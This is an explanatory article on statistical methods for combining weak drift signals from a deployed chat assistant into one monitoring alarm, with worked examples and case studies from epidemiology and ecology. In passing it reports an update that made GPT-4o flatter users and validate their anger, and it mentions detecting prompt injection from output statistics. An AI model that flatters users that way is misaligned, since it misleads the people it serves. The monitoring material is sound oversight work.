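# Combining weak drift signals into one alarm: weights, correlated signals and double-counting

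## What a composite drift alarm is made of

A composite drift alarm is a method for detecting drift in a deployed AI system, meaning a difference in its inputs or behaviour from those of a baseline period. The system's operators measure several properties of its behaviour at regular intervals, put each change on a common scale, add the changes into a single number, and investigate when that number passes a limit. Adding the changes helps because drift may show slightly in many properties and clearly in none of them. However, somebody has to decide how much each property counts, and properties that rise and fall together can make one change look like several.

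### Systems that change without notice

The monitored system usually includes more than a model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, also counts the data pipelines, the servers, and the applications that use the model's outputs. A fault in any of these can worsen the results while the system keeps returning replies that look valid.

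A company that rents a language model through an API (the interface its software uses to send prompts and receive replies) may not be told when the provider changes something. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 API endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. It recorded the probabilities returned with a single token (a word or piece of a word) and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. These were hard to confirm. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

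Developers miss changes in their own products too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding assistant in spring 2026 to three separate changes, each of which affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. At first, the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal user feedback. One change, an instruction that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, passed weeks of internal testing before one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar case from the year before, in which a routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model.

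OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. Each component of the update had looked beneficial, evaluations and user trials generally looked good, and only some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. None of these accounts mentions a composite alarm, so nobody can say whether one would have caught the trouble sooner. There is some reason to doubt that it would have in OpenAI's case, because the company had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and combining other measurements can't make up for a missing one.

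### Why labels are not enough

The direct way to find out whether a system has got worse is to compare its outputs with labels, which are verified correct answers or known outcomes. Labels are scarce after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists missing labels among the barriers to monitoring and quotes a paper that describes labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

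*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait for ground truth the "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. In clinical use it can last months or years. For a chat assistant it may never end, since many users do not report whether the advice was good and many questions have no single right answer.

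Monitoring teams therefore use indirect signals, which they can compute immediately from the inputs and outputs. Solozobov tested a composite of such signals on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset, with artificial drift and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The composite detected drift in every run in which the inputs changed. It missed drift that changed only the relation between the inputs and fraud, which no method using the inputs alone could have detected. The same problem occurs with text. If an assistant began to give wrong answers with the same number of words, lists and hedges as before, none of those measurements would change.

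The alarm can also fire when nothing is wrong, because many changes do no harm. An alarm from indirect signals is a good reason to read some transcripts, but it does not by itself show that the system has got worse. There is also little evidence on how well monitoring of any kind works in practice. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present an approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

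### Two windows and a set of descriptors

To look for drift, a team compares a reference window, a stable period that represents normal behaviour, with a detection window, the recent period being checked. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) gives these as the usual names. The reference window can stay fixed or slide forward, and *STUDD* (2021), a paper on detecting drift without labels, illustrates both designs. A sliding window adapts to harmless change, such as a new season's questions, but slow deterioration also becomes part of the baseline.

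According to the process-mining survey, small windows may lead to false positives and large ones to false negatives. An average over few conversations varies more by chance, while in a long window the good data on either side of a short-lived fault dilute it. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reports that small windows suit sudden drift but might not capture gradual drift.

The team compares a set of descriptors between the windows. A descriptor is one named, measurable property of the system's inputs or outputs. Evidently AI's *Monitoring text data quality and data drift with descriptors*, course material from a company that makes monitoring software, gives examples for text: length, the share of words outside a known vocabulary, mentions of a competitor, sentiment, or a grade from another language model (which costs more and is not always reliable). Descriptors turn text into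 numbers, so the ordinary tools for tabular data apply, and each number still has a meaning that a person can check by reading the text.

In a separate tutorial, Evidently AI took 5,000 shop reviews as reference data and another 5,000 as current data, and deliberately picked negative reviews for the current set. The sentiment descriptor detected the shift without any labels. That was an easy case, but crude descriptors can also detect changes in language models. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of model output on features as simple as word count and the share of words with more than six characters, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the models in the study, this was enough to tell whether two samples taken at different times came from the same model. It also detected changes due to subtle prompt injection, in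 which someone slips instructions into the model's input.

### From a change to a z-score

To combine twelve extra words per reply with a change of half a percentage point in the refusal rate, the team has to express both in the same unit. The natural unit is each descriptor's own normal variation.

That variation can be considerable even when nothing has changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeatedly sent identical prompts to two models at temperature 0, the setting that should make output repeatable. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. Small changes to the wording of the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model whose rate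 of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. We cannot tell whether that rise reflects a real change without knowing how much two runs of an unchanged model would differ.

The z-score puts a descriptor's change in proportion to that noise:

z = (value in the detection window − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a value from the mean. Its square is the variance, the average squared distance. Suppose an assistant's replies average 220 words in stable weeks, the weekly averages have a standard deviation of 10 words, and this week's average is 232. Then z = (232 − 220) / 10 = 1.2.

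The figure of 10 words measures how much the weekly averages vary. Individual replies vary far more, from a single line to several pages, and dividing by their standard deviation would make almost any weekly change look negligible. When each descriptor is divided by the standard deviation of its weekly values, the z-scores of stable weeks have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1, so the team can add the z-score of a word count to that of a percentage.

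### Weights, threshold and errors

A signal is the z-score of one descriptor as it enters the sum, with its sign set so that a positive value means movement in the worrying direction. The composite C is a weighted sum of k signals:

C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Each w is a nominal weight. A signal with a weight of 2 counts twice as much as one with a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 removes a signal. The team sets a threshold for C using data from a stable period. If C reaches the threshold, the alarm goes off and somebody investigates.

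C will sometimes exceed the threshold by chance when nothing has changed, which is a false alarm. A miss is real drift that leaves C below the threshold. Power is the probability of an alarm when drift of a given size is present, so a composite with 70% power misses that drift 30% of the time. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also reduces power. To improve one without worsening the other, the team needs less noisy measurements or a better way of combining them.

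Power also determines how reassuring it is when an alarm stays quiet. If an alarm doesn't go off for a year, the system may be stable, or the alarm may be too insensitive to detect a change. Kaplan's method therefore includes a bound on how large a change could still be present when a test finds nothing.

### A chat assistant with five descriptors

Suppose the operator of a chat assistant checks five descriptors every week: reply length, number of list items, reading difficulty, refusal rate and hedging rate. Software can compute the first three directly from the text. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of how presentation affects users' choices between chatbot answers, counts list items by searching for bullets and numbered entries. Its measures of reading difficulty include the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which converts sentence length and syllables per word into a school grade.

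Refusal rate is the share of requests that the assistant declines, and hedging rate is the share of replies with qualifying phrases such as "this may depend on your situation". Measuring either one requires a classifier or a list of phrases. They are worth tracking because, as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out, a model may become more cautious and less informative, or refuse more often, while its public name stays the same.

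Before looking at the week's data, the operator declared a rise to be the worrying direction for all five. The figures are these:

| Descriptor | Baseline mean | Standard deviation of weekly values | Week examined | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length (words) | 220 | 10 | 232 | 1.2 |
| List items per reply | 3.0 | 0.25 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Reading difficulty (school grade) | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
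| Refusal rate | 4.0% | 0.5 points | 4.6% | 1.2 |
| Hedging rate | 15.0% | 2.0 points | 17.4% | 1.2 |

Some of the five descriptors move together. Correlation measures how closely two quantities do this, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (in lockstep). In the assistant's stable weeks, reply length, list items and reading difficulty correlate at 0.8 with one another. When reply length is one standard deviation above its mean, list items are on average 0.8 standard deviations above theirs, plausibly because a longer reply has room for a longer list. Refusal rate and hedging rate are independent of each other and of the other three descriptors, so knowing one of them doesn't help predict the others. Because the three correlated descriptors overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence of drift than agreement among three independent ones would be.

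The one-sided p-value is the probability of a reading at least this far in the declared direction if nothing has changed. Assuming the weekly values are normally distributed, a z of 1.2 has a p-value of 0.115, so a perfectly stable assistant would produce a reading at least this high on any given descriptor in about six weeks of the year. A common threshold is a p-value below 0.05, which requires a z above about 1.645, and none of the five descriptors comes close. The test can be one-sided only because the direction was declared in advance. Otherwise, a fall of the same size would have counted as equally suspicious, and the p-value would double to 0.23.

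Watching one descriptor for longer is of limited help. Suppose drift has permanently raised reply length by 1.2 standard deviations. The weekly readings will then scatter around 1.2, and only about a third of them will pass the threshold of 1.645. Raising the threshold to 2.33 reduces false alarms on that descriptor from 5% of stable weeks to 1%, but it also reduces power to about 13%.

With every weight set to 1, the composite for the week is 5 × 1.2 = 6.0. Whether 6.0 is unusually high depends on how much the sum varies in stable weeks, and the correlation among three of its terms increases that variation.

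## Why several weak signals can reveal a shift together

Suppose for now that the assistant's five signals are independent, although three of them in fact move together. A reading of 1.2 on any one signal is ordinary, but five such readings in the same week would be unusual. When the operator adds the signals, the chance errors partly cancel because some are positive and others negative, while the drift accumulates because it pushes every signal the same way.

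### How shifts and errors add

Each signal consists of a shift and an error:

zᵢ = d + eᵢ

Here d is the true shift in standard deviations, for the moment the same for every signal, and eᵢ is the week's chance error, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The sum of n signals is

z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ = nd + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

The shift is now n times as large. To see how much the errors have grown, square their sum. The result contains n squared errors, each of which averages 1, and cross products such as 2e₁e₂. When the errors are independent, the cross products average 0, because a high e₁ tells us nothing about whether e₂ will be high or low. The variance of the sum is therefore n, and its standard deviation is √n. Dividing the sum by √n puts it back on the scale of a z-score, and the average value of the result is

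nd / √n = d√n

Four signals therefore double the apparent size of a common shift, and nine triple it.

For the assistant, the standardised composite is 6.0 / √5 = 6.0 / 2.236 = 2.68, which has a one-sided p-value of about 0.004. A stable assistant would produce a week like this about once in five years, whereas any single descriptor reaches 1.2 about six times a year. (The true figure is less impressive, because three of the signals overlap.)

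Adding signals gives this gain in the first week. Averaging one descriptor over five weeks would give the same gain if one week's error does not carry over into the next, but the operator would have to wait five weeks and would learn only about that descriptor.

### How many signals it takes

The composite came to 2.68 because every reading that week was exactly 1.2. If drift has moved each descriptor by 1.2 standard deviations, single readings will scatter around 1.2 and the standardised composite will scatter around 2.68, so in some weeks it will fall short of the threshold.

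Suppose the operator accepts a false alarm in 1% of stable weeks, which sets the threshold at 2.33, and wants 80% power. A normally distributed quantity lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its own mean 80% of the time. The mean of the composite must therefore be 0.84 above the threshold:

1.2√n = 2.33 + 0.84 = 3.17

This gives √n = 2.64 and n = 6.97, so the operator needs about seven independent signals. The table shows how power grows as n increases toward seven.

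| Independent signals, each shifted by 1.2 | Mean of the standardised composite | Power at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 13% |
| 2 | 1.70 | 26% |
| 3 | 2.08 | 40% |
| 5 | 2.68 | 64% |
| 7 | 3.17 | 80% |
| 10 | 3.79 | 93% |

Even with five independent signals, the alarm would miss this drift in more than a third of weeks. Smaller shifts are much harder to detect because the number of signals required grows with the square of 1/d. A shift of 0.6 requires 28 independent signals, and a shift of 0.3 requires about 112. A team can easily write 112 descriptors of a chat assistant's replies but would struggle to find 112 that vary independently.

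### What the argument assumes

The cross products average 0 only if the signals' errors are uncorrelated. When one chance event, such as a week of unusually long questions, raises several signals together, their errors add instead of cancelling, so √n is too small a divisor.

The operator must also know in advance which direction counts as worrying for each signal. If the refusal and hedging rates had fallen by 1.2 standard deviations instead of rising, the sum would have been 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2. That is only 0.54 after standardising, with a p-value of 0.30, although every signal had moved as far as before. Such drift is plausible, since an assistant could easily become wordier and less cautious at the same time. Flipping the signs after seeing the week's data, so that every shift counts as positive, would raise a false alarm in more than half of all stable weeks. In a stable week, five independent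 z-scores with their minus signs removed add up to about 4.0 on average, and a test at the 5% level requires only 3.68.

Pooling also magnifies errors in the baseline. If a harmless seasonal change in users' questions lifts each descriptor by 0.3 standard deviations, the false-alarm rate on a single descriptor rises from 1% to about 2%. In the composite of five, the shift grows to 0.3 × √5 = 0.67 standard deviations, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 5%. The arithmetic is the same whether the common shift comes from a fault in the model or from an outdated reference window.

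Finally, the drift has to reach most of the signals. The shifts need not be equal, because the composite depends on their average, but each signal that doesn't shift adds only error to the composite.

### Combining tests: Stouffer, Fisher and O'Brien

A composite with equal weights and independent signals is equivalent to Stouffer's method, which statisticians have long used to combine the results of separate tests. The method converts each one-sided p-value into the corresponding z-score, adds the z-scores and divides by √n. For the assistant, five p-values of 0.115 become five z-scores of 1.2, which again combine to 2.68.

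Fisher's method works with the logarithms of the p-values instead:

X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

When nothing has changed and the tests are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard reference curve for sums of squared errors, with 2n degrees of freedom. The assistant's five p-values give X = 21.6 on 10 degrees of freedom, for a combined p-value of about 0.017. This is weaker evidence than the 0.004 from Stouffer's method on the same readings.

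The two methods differ because the logarithm in Fisher's method gives a lot of weight to a single very small p-value. For five other tests, one with a z-score of 3.5 and four with z-scores of 0, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.014 and Stouffer's gives about 0.059. Stouffer's method is therefore the better choice for drift that spreads thinly over many descriptors, which is the kind a composite is meant to detect.

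Clinical trials have a similar problem when doctors judge a treatment by several outcomes and none improves decisively. O'Brien (1984), in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints*, compared five tests for a difference, aiming for power when one treatment is better on every outcome. The recommended procedure ranks all patients from both groups together on each outcome, adds up each patient's ranks, and compares these totals between the two groups with an ordinary test. In all the simulations, it had relatively good power and accurately controlled the false-positive rate.

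A monitoring team could use the test by treating weeks as patients. With 52 reference weeks and 4 recent ones, it would rank the 56 weeks from 1 to 56 on each of the five descriptors, reversing the order for any descriptor where a fall is the worrying direction. It would then add up each week's five ranks, and the average total would be 5 × 28.5 = 142.5. Recent weeks with totals well above this would rank high across the descriptors generally, even if they set no record on any of them. Using ranks also limits the effect of one extreme reading, because the highest value counts as 56 however large it is.

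The test also doesn't assume that the outcomes are independent, because it measures the variation of the totals directly. If long replies and long lists tend to occur in the same weeks, the totals vary more and the test requires a larger difference. However, it needs several weeks in the detection window, and its false-alarm rate may differ from the intended rate if the two windows differ in variability as well as level. *Adjusting O'Brien's Test to Control Type I Error* (Huang, Tilley and colleagues, 2005) extends the method to that case.

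### Early warnings of COVID-19

The arithmetic is certain if its conditions hold, but only field data can show how often they do. Epidemiologists had an urgent reason to try combining faster signals in 2020, because official counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths lagged well behind infections. Kogan, Clemente and colleagues (2021) examined six such signals for US states between March and September 2020 in *An early warning approach to monitor COVID-19 activity with multiple digital traces*: Google searches, Twitter posts, clinicians' searches in the medical reference service UpToDate, readings from internet-connected thermometers, phone mobility data, and the predictions of an epidemic model. They left out mobility when looking for growth, because its relation to later infections depended on how many people in the area were already ill.

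For each source and each day, the researchers fitted an exponential curve to the previous 14 days and calculated the probability that the growth rate was zero or negative. They treated this as a p-value and recorded a warning when it fell below 0.05. A warning counted as successful if growth in confirmed cases, deaths or excess flu-like illness followed within 30 days. Apart from UpToDate, no single source gave advance warning of more than 60% of these events. The combined indicator did so for about 75%, a higher rate than any single source for all three outcomes. Most of the remaining errors were misses, and when a source did give a warning, an outbreak usually followed.

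This result supports the square-root argument less directly than it seems to. Kogan and colleagues combined the p-values using the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of 1/p, because it does not require the sources to be independent. But the harmonic mean of several numbers is never lower than the smallest of them, so the combined indicator could not fall below 0.05 on a day when every source was above it. With equal weights, the assistant's five p-values of 0.115 would have a harmonic mean of 0.115, which would not raise an alarm. The gain in sensitivity must have come mainly from coverage, with some sources giving clear warnings of outbreaks that others missed. That is a good reason to monitor several things, but it is a different benefit from combining several unclear warnings into a clear one.

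The paper acknowledges that Fisher's method would have been more sensitive, but would have produced more false positives if the sources were not independent. The researchers also tried a separate method, closer to true pooling, which used each source to estimate probabilities for when the next rise in cases would begin, then multiplied those probabilities together as if the sources were independent. They trained it on data from March to May and tested it on data from June to September, when it predicted half of the rises two weeks ahead and three-quarters one week ahead.

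Later results are mixed. *Development of an early alert model for pandemic situations in Germany* (Wang, Lentzen and colleagues, 2023) applied the harmonic mean to German searches and tweets about symptoms. It scored the warnings by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when misses and false alarms are both few. For confirmed cases, the combined source scored 0.59, against 0.50 for Google alone and 0.47 for Twitter alone. For deaths it scored only 0.27. A neural network trained on both sources reached 0.98 for cases, though the test period lasted only about five weeks. In the United States, *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (2022) tested machine-learning methods on 97 counties in real time, and they often predicted outbreaks one to six weeks ahead. Such models learn from past outbreaks how to use each source, and a team with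 few recorded cases of drift cannot train them this way.

### Collapsing populations and changing lakes

Ecologists have tested something much closer to a composite drift alarm. A population or ecosystem near a tipping point may recover more slowly from small disturbances, so that its numbers fluctuate more widely and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) looked for these early warnings in tubes of *Didinium nasutum*, a single-celled predator. They reduced the food supply to nothing over 10, 15 or 20 days in some tubes and kept it constant in others.

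Clements and Ozgul tracked seven indicators. Five came from the daily counts, including the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and two were the mean and standard deviation of the predators' body size. Each day, they subtracted each indicator's long-run mean from its current value and divided the result by its long-run standard deviation. They reversed the sign of the two indicators that should fall before a collapse, then added the results with equal weights. They tested all 127 possible combinations, including each indicator on its own. A combination gave a warning when it rose one or two standard deviations above its running mean.

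The most reliable combination overall was the coefficient of variation plus the two measures of body size, which again outperformed each of its indicators used alone. With the stricter threshold of two standard deviations, the leading combinations detected up to 65% of collapses in advance and gave false warnings in about 10% of the stable populations. However, with the looser threshold and the middle rate of food reduction, a single indicator, the rate of return to equilibrium, was the most reliable.

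The best-performing sum used only three of the seven indicators. Three of the four it left out (two measures of autocorrelation and the return rate, which is the reciprocal of one of them) are mathematically very similar, so including them all would have added little information. But the ranking is based on only 16 populations that crossed the tipping point and 10 that stayed stable, so a 10% false-positive rate means one false alarm. With 127 combinations tested on so few cases, the best one probably came first partly by luck. Clements and Ozgul call the choice of indicators preliminary.

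*Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* (Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard, 2019), a later study of overexploited fish stocks, found that signals from abundance and from traits such as body size each appeared before a stock recovered, and that the two together gave the best predictions. The first experiment also showed a benefit from combining different kinds of measurement.

But signals may not all move at once. In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) gradually polluted populations of another single-celled organism and saw behaviour change first, then body form, then numbers, as theory predicts. The COVID-19 sources also moved in turn in spring 2020, when Twitter was the first source to show growth in 35 of the states and UpToDate was the last in 37. Early in such a sequence, most signals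 still add only noise, so a composite may be weakest when a warning would be most useful.

The least encouraging results come from lakes. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, theory gives stronger reason to expect these warnings to work in shallow lakes than in any other ecosystem. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the warnings on long-term plankton records from nine lakes. (This is not the O'Brien of the rank test.) The warnings are meant to precede a critical transition, in which a system crosses a tipping point and flips from one stable state to another. The team measured how often each method correctly classified 44 series that led up to such a transition and 242 that did not, some of which changed abruptly in other ways. It included stable series because earlier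 studies had concentrated on systems already known to have changed and so revealed little about false alarms.

Methods that pooled information from several plankton series did slightly better than methods that used one series at a time. In their best versions, the pooled methods were right with a probability of 0.59 on monthly data, against 0.57 for the single-series methods, and 0.71 against 0.67 on yearly data. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For the pooled methods on monthly data, the 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 0.77, which includes 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The figures are also averages over groups of methods, so they do not show that pooling beat the best single indicator. The study used the data processing that made correct predictions most likely in the lakes with a critical transition, so the figures are close to a best case.

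O'Brien and colleagues also tested sums of several indicators calculated from a single series of plankton densities, without the body-size measurements that had helped in the laboratory. These sums reliably identified series with no approaching critical transition, but only about half of those with one.

The conditions of the square-root argument help explain the contrast. In the laboratory, one known cause acted on one species, and the experimenters could predict which way body size would move. In the lakes, species showed the expected slowing to different degrees or not at all, and the animal and plant plankton of the same lake could change in different ways. Seasonal cycles and high natural variability also made the baseline unsteady. Pooling such series adds noise from every series, even though only a few contain a shift. A monitored chat assistant is probably more like the lakes than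 the laboratory, since its operator rarely knows beforehand what will cause the next drift or which descriptors it will move.

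## When only a few signals move

Some faults change only one behaviour. For example, a new safety instruction might make a chat assistant refuse more requests without changing the usual length, layout or hedging of its answers. Drift that moves only one or a few descriptors is called concentrated drift, and adding signals together makes it harder to detect.

Suppose the assistant's refusal rate rises by three standard deviations, from 4.0% to 5.5%, while the other four descriptors stay at their baseline means. Treating the five signals as independent again gives a standardised sum of 3 / √5 = 1.34, with a p-value of about 0.09. The refusal rate alone has a z-score of 3, with a p-value of 0.00135. A stable assistant would produce a refusal rate this high about once in 14 years, but a sum this high about once every eleven weeks.

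### The sum against the largest signal

An operator who expects concentrated drift can watch the largest signal instead of the sum. The threshold then has to be stricter, because any of the five signals could read high by chance in a given week. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of signals. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level even when the signals are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. For the refusal rate, the corrected p-value is 5 × 0.00135, or about 0.007.

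The ranking reverses for the week in which all five signals stood at 1.2. There the sum gave a p-value of about 0.004, while the largest signal has a p-value of 0.115, which becomes 0.58 after the correction. (Bonferroni is somewhat too strict here. The exact figure for five independent signals is 0.46, which is still nowhere near an alarm.)

Adding more signals widens the gap. If one signal moves and the rest stay at 0, it must reach 2.33 × √n for the sum of all n signals to pass a 1% threshold, which is 5.2 with five signals and 23 with a hundred. With the Bonferroni correction, it needs to reach only 2.88 with five and 3.72 with a hundred.

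This trade-off is well known in the monitoring of many data streams. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016), motivated by disease surveillance and sensor networks, describes the maximum as working well when a change affects one or very few streams, and the sum as working well only when the change affects many. *Efficient Global Monitoring Statistics for High-Dimensional Data* (2017) makes the same comparison and notes that, in practice, usually nobody knows in advance how many streams will be abnormal.

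### Changes of opposite sign

Large rises and falls can cancel completely, not just partly as in the previous section's example. If the assistant starts refusing borderline requests it used to answer with caveats, refusals might rise by three standard deviations, to 5.5%, while hedging falls by three, to 9%. The composite is then 3 − 3 = 0.

The largest-signal rule still detects the rise in refusals. It would miss the fall in hedging because the operator declared only a rise to be worrying. The operator can use two-sided p-values to watch both directions. A single reading of 3 in either direction then has a corrected p-value of 0.013.

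Geneticists have the same problem when they test whether the rare variants in a gene affect a trait. *Methodology for the analysis of rare genetic variation* explains that "burden" tests, which add up the variants, assume that all of them push the trait in the same direction. Researchers can instead estimate each variant's direction from the data and flip the signs to match. To correct for the false alarms this would cause, they shuffle the trait values among the people in the study, repeat the whole procedure many times, and compare the real total with the shuffled ones. They can also learn the signs from part of the data and test them on the rest. A monitoring team could similarly apply one week's signs to the next week's data, but this would delay the alarm by a week.

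### Rules between the sum and the maximum

Several rules fall between these two extremes. The simplest adds only the few largest signals, which Liu and colleagues call order-thresholding. They also consider adding only the signals above a fixed cut-off. Both rules are meant to leave out unchanged streams, which would contribute only noise. In order-thresholding, the operator adds the week's r largest signals and compares the total with totals calculated the same way in stable weeks. This comparison is necessary because picking the largest signals raises the total even when nothing has changed. The two largest of five independent signals add up to about 1.66 in an average stable week.

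A different rule squares the signals before adding them:

Q = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²

Squaring removes the minus signs, so opposite changes cannot cancel. It also gives large signals more influence. In stable weeks with independent signals, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom and averages n. For the assistant that refuses instead of hedging, Q = 9 + 9 = 18, compared with an average of 5, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

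The table gives p-values for four patterns, each chosen to suit a different rule. The rules that use the sum, the largest signal or the two largest signals count only rises.

| Pattern in the five signals | Sum | Largest, with Bonferroni | Largest two | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate at 3, others at 0 | 0.09 | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Refusal and hedging rates at 2.2, others at 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
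| All five at 1.2 | 0.004 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Length, list items and difficulty at 2; refusals and hedging at −2 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The sum of squares does badly when all five signals rise together, because squaring discards their shared direction. *Association analysis of mitochondrial DNA heteroplasmic variants* reports the same in genetics, where the burden test has more power than a test based on squares when the effects share a direction. An operator who can confidently say which directions are worrying should therefore keep the signs.

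*On Robust Association Testing for Quantitative Traits and Rare Variants* describes a family of tests that includes most of these rules. Each test raises the signals to some power and adds them. A power of 1 gives the plain sum and a power of 2 gives the sum of squares. As the power increases, the largest signal counts for more, until only the maximum matters. With a power of 1, the refusal rate at 3 contributes 3, while five signals at 1.2 contribute 6 in total. With a power of 2 the contributions are 9 and 7.2, and with a power of 4 they are 81 and about 10.

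According to *FunSPU*, the smallest p-value from several powers is not a genuine p-value, because each extra power tried is another chance to get a small value by luck. *FunSPU* corrects for this by resampling the data to see how small the smallest p-value tends to be when there is no effect.

### Higher criticism

The refusal rate moved far enough to stand out by itself. Drift can also affect a small minority of signals, each too weakly to stand out, and both the sum and the maximum may then miss it. Higher criticism is a rule for this case, which Donoho and Jin (2004) developed in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5 on average.

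Tukey's idea was to test whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin extend this from the 5% level to many levels at once. The operator converts the n signals to p-values and sorts them from smallest to largest. For the i-th smallest, the operator then compares i/n, the fraction of p-values at or below that value, with the value itself, which is the fraction that chance would give:

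HCᵢ = √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

The denominator puts the difference on the scale of a z-score. The operator calculates this score for each p-value in the smaller half and takes the highest.

Suppose the operator measures the five descriptors separately for each of 200 conversation topics, which gives 1,000 signals. In one week, 21 of them have p-values of 0.01 or less, compared with 10 expected by chance, and the smallest is 0.0004. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest by 1,000, which gives 0.4. The 11 extra readings add about 29 to a sum whose standard deviation is √1,000 = 32, so the sum rises by less than one standard deviation. Higher criticism gives √1,000 × (0.021 − 0.01) / √(0.01 × 0.99) = 3.5.

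To judge whether 3.5 is high, the operator needs to know how the statistic behaves when nothing has changed. One very small p-value can occasionally make it enormous, so Donoho and Jin recommend a variant that ignores p-values of 1/n or less. Their 2014 paper, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, gives simulated thresholds for 1,000 independent tests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 10.08 for the original statistic and 3.95 for the variant. At 5%, the variant's threshold is 3.17, so a score of 3.5 would raise an alarm at 5% but not at 1%.

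In theory, the best rule depends on how many signals shift. If m of n signals shift by d, the standardised sum shifts by md/√n, so it hardly moves when m is well below √n. Donoho and Jin show that, for very large n and shifts too small to stand out individually, the maximum does as well as any test can if m is below about the fourth root of n. With 10,000 signals, the sum needs roughly 100 or more to shift, and the maximum is best when fewer than about 10 do. Higher criticism works both between these ranges and where the maximum is best. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) found the same boundaries for regression coefficients, with the sum of squares in place of the plain sum.

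With five signals, higher criticism has hardly any gap to fill, since √5 is 2.2 and the fourth root of 5 is 1.5. Its recommended variant would discard the refusal rate in the running example, because that p-value is below 1/5. Higher criticism is meant for hundreds of signals, and Donoho and Jin leave open how well their theory describes small samples.

Higher criticism might also be useful for diagnosis in a large monitoring system. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) applies it to data that arrive over time. The procedure tests each stream for a change using all its readings so far, then combines the p-values. When the alarm goes off, the p-value at which the statistic peaked serves as a cut-off, and every stream at or below it is flagged as possibly changed. In the example above, the operator would get a list of about 21 topic-and-descriptor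 pairs to investigate, and roughly half of them would be there by chance.

### Running two alarms side by side

An operator with five descriptors can watch for both concentrated and widespread drift more simply by running a sum rule and a largest-signal rule together and investigating if either raises an alarm. If each rule has a 1% false-alarm rate, the pair could raise false alarms in up to 2% of stable weeks. To keep the total at 1%, the operator can give each rule 0.5%. The sum's threshold then rises from 2.33 to 2.58, and each individual signal's threshold rises from 2.88 to 3.09.

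The table shows the power when the true shift is 3 in the refusal rate alone or 1.2 in each of the five descriptors, with the week's random errors added.

| Rule, with false alarms in at most 1% of stable weeks | Refusal rate alone shifted by 3 | All five shifted by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 16% | 64% |
| Largest signal only | 55% | 21% |
| Both, 0.5% each | at least 47% | at least 54% |
| Both, 0.8% for the sum and 0.2% for the largest signal | at least 36% | at least 61% |

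The equal split lowers power against widespread drift by about ten percentage points and triples it against concentrated drift. An operator who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect should probably accept that trade-off. A team that expects mostly widespread drift could give the sum a larger share, as in the last row, and a team worried mainly about one descriptor could give it a smaller one.

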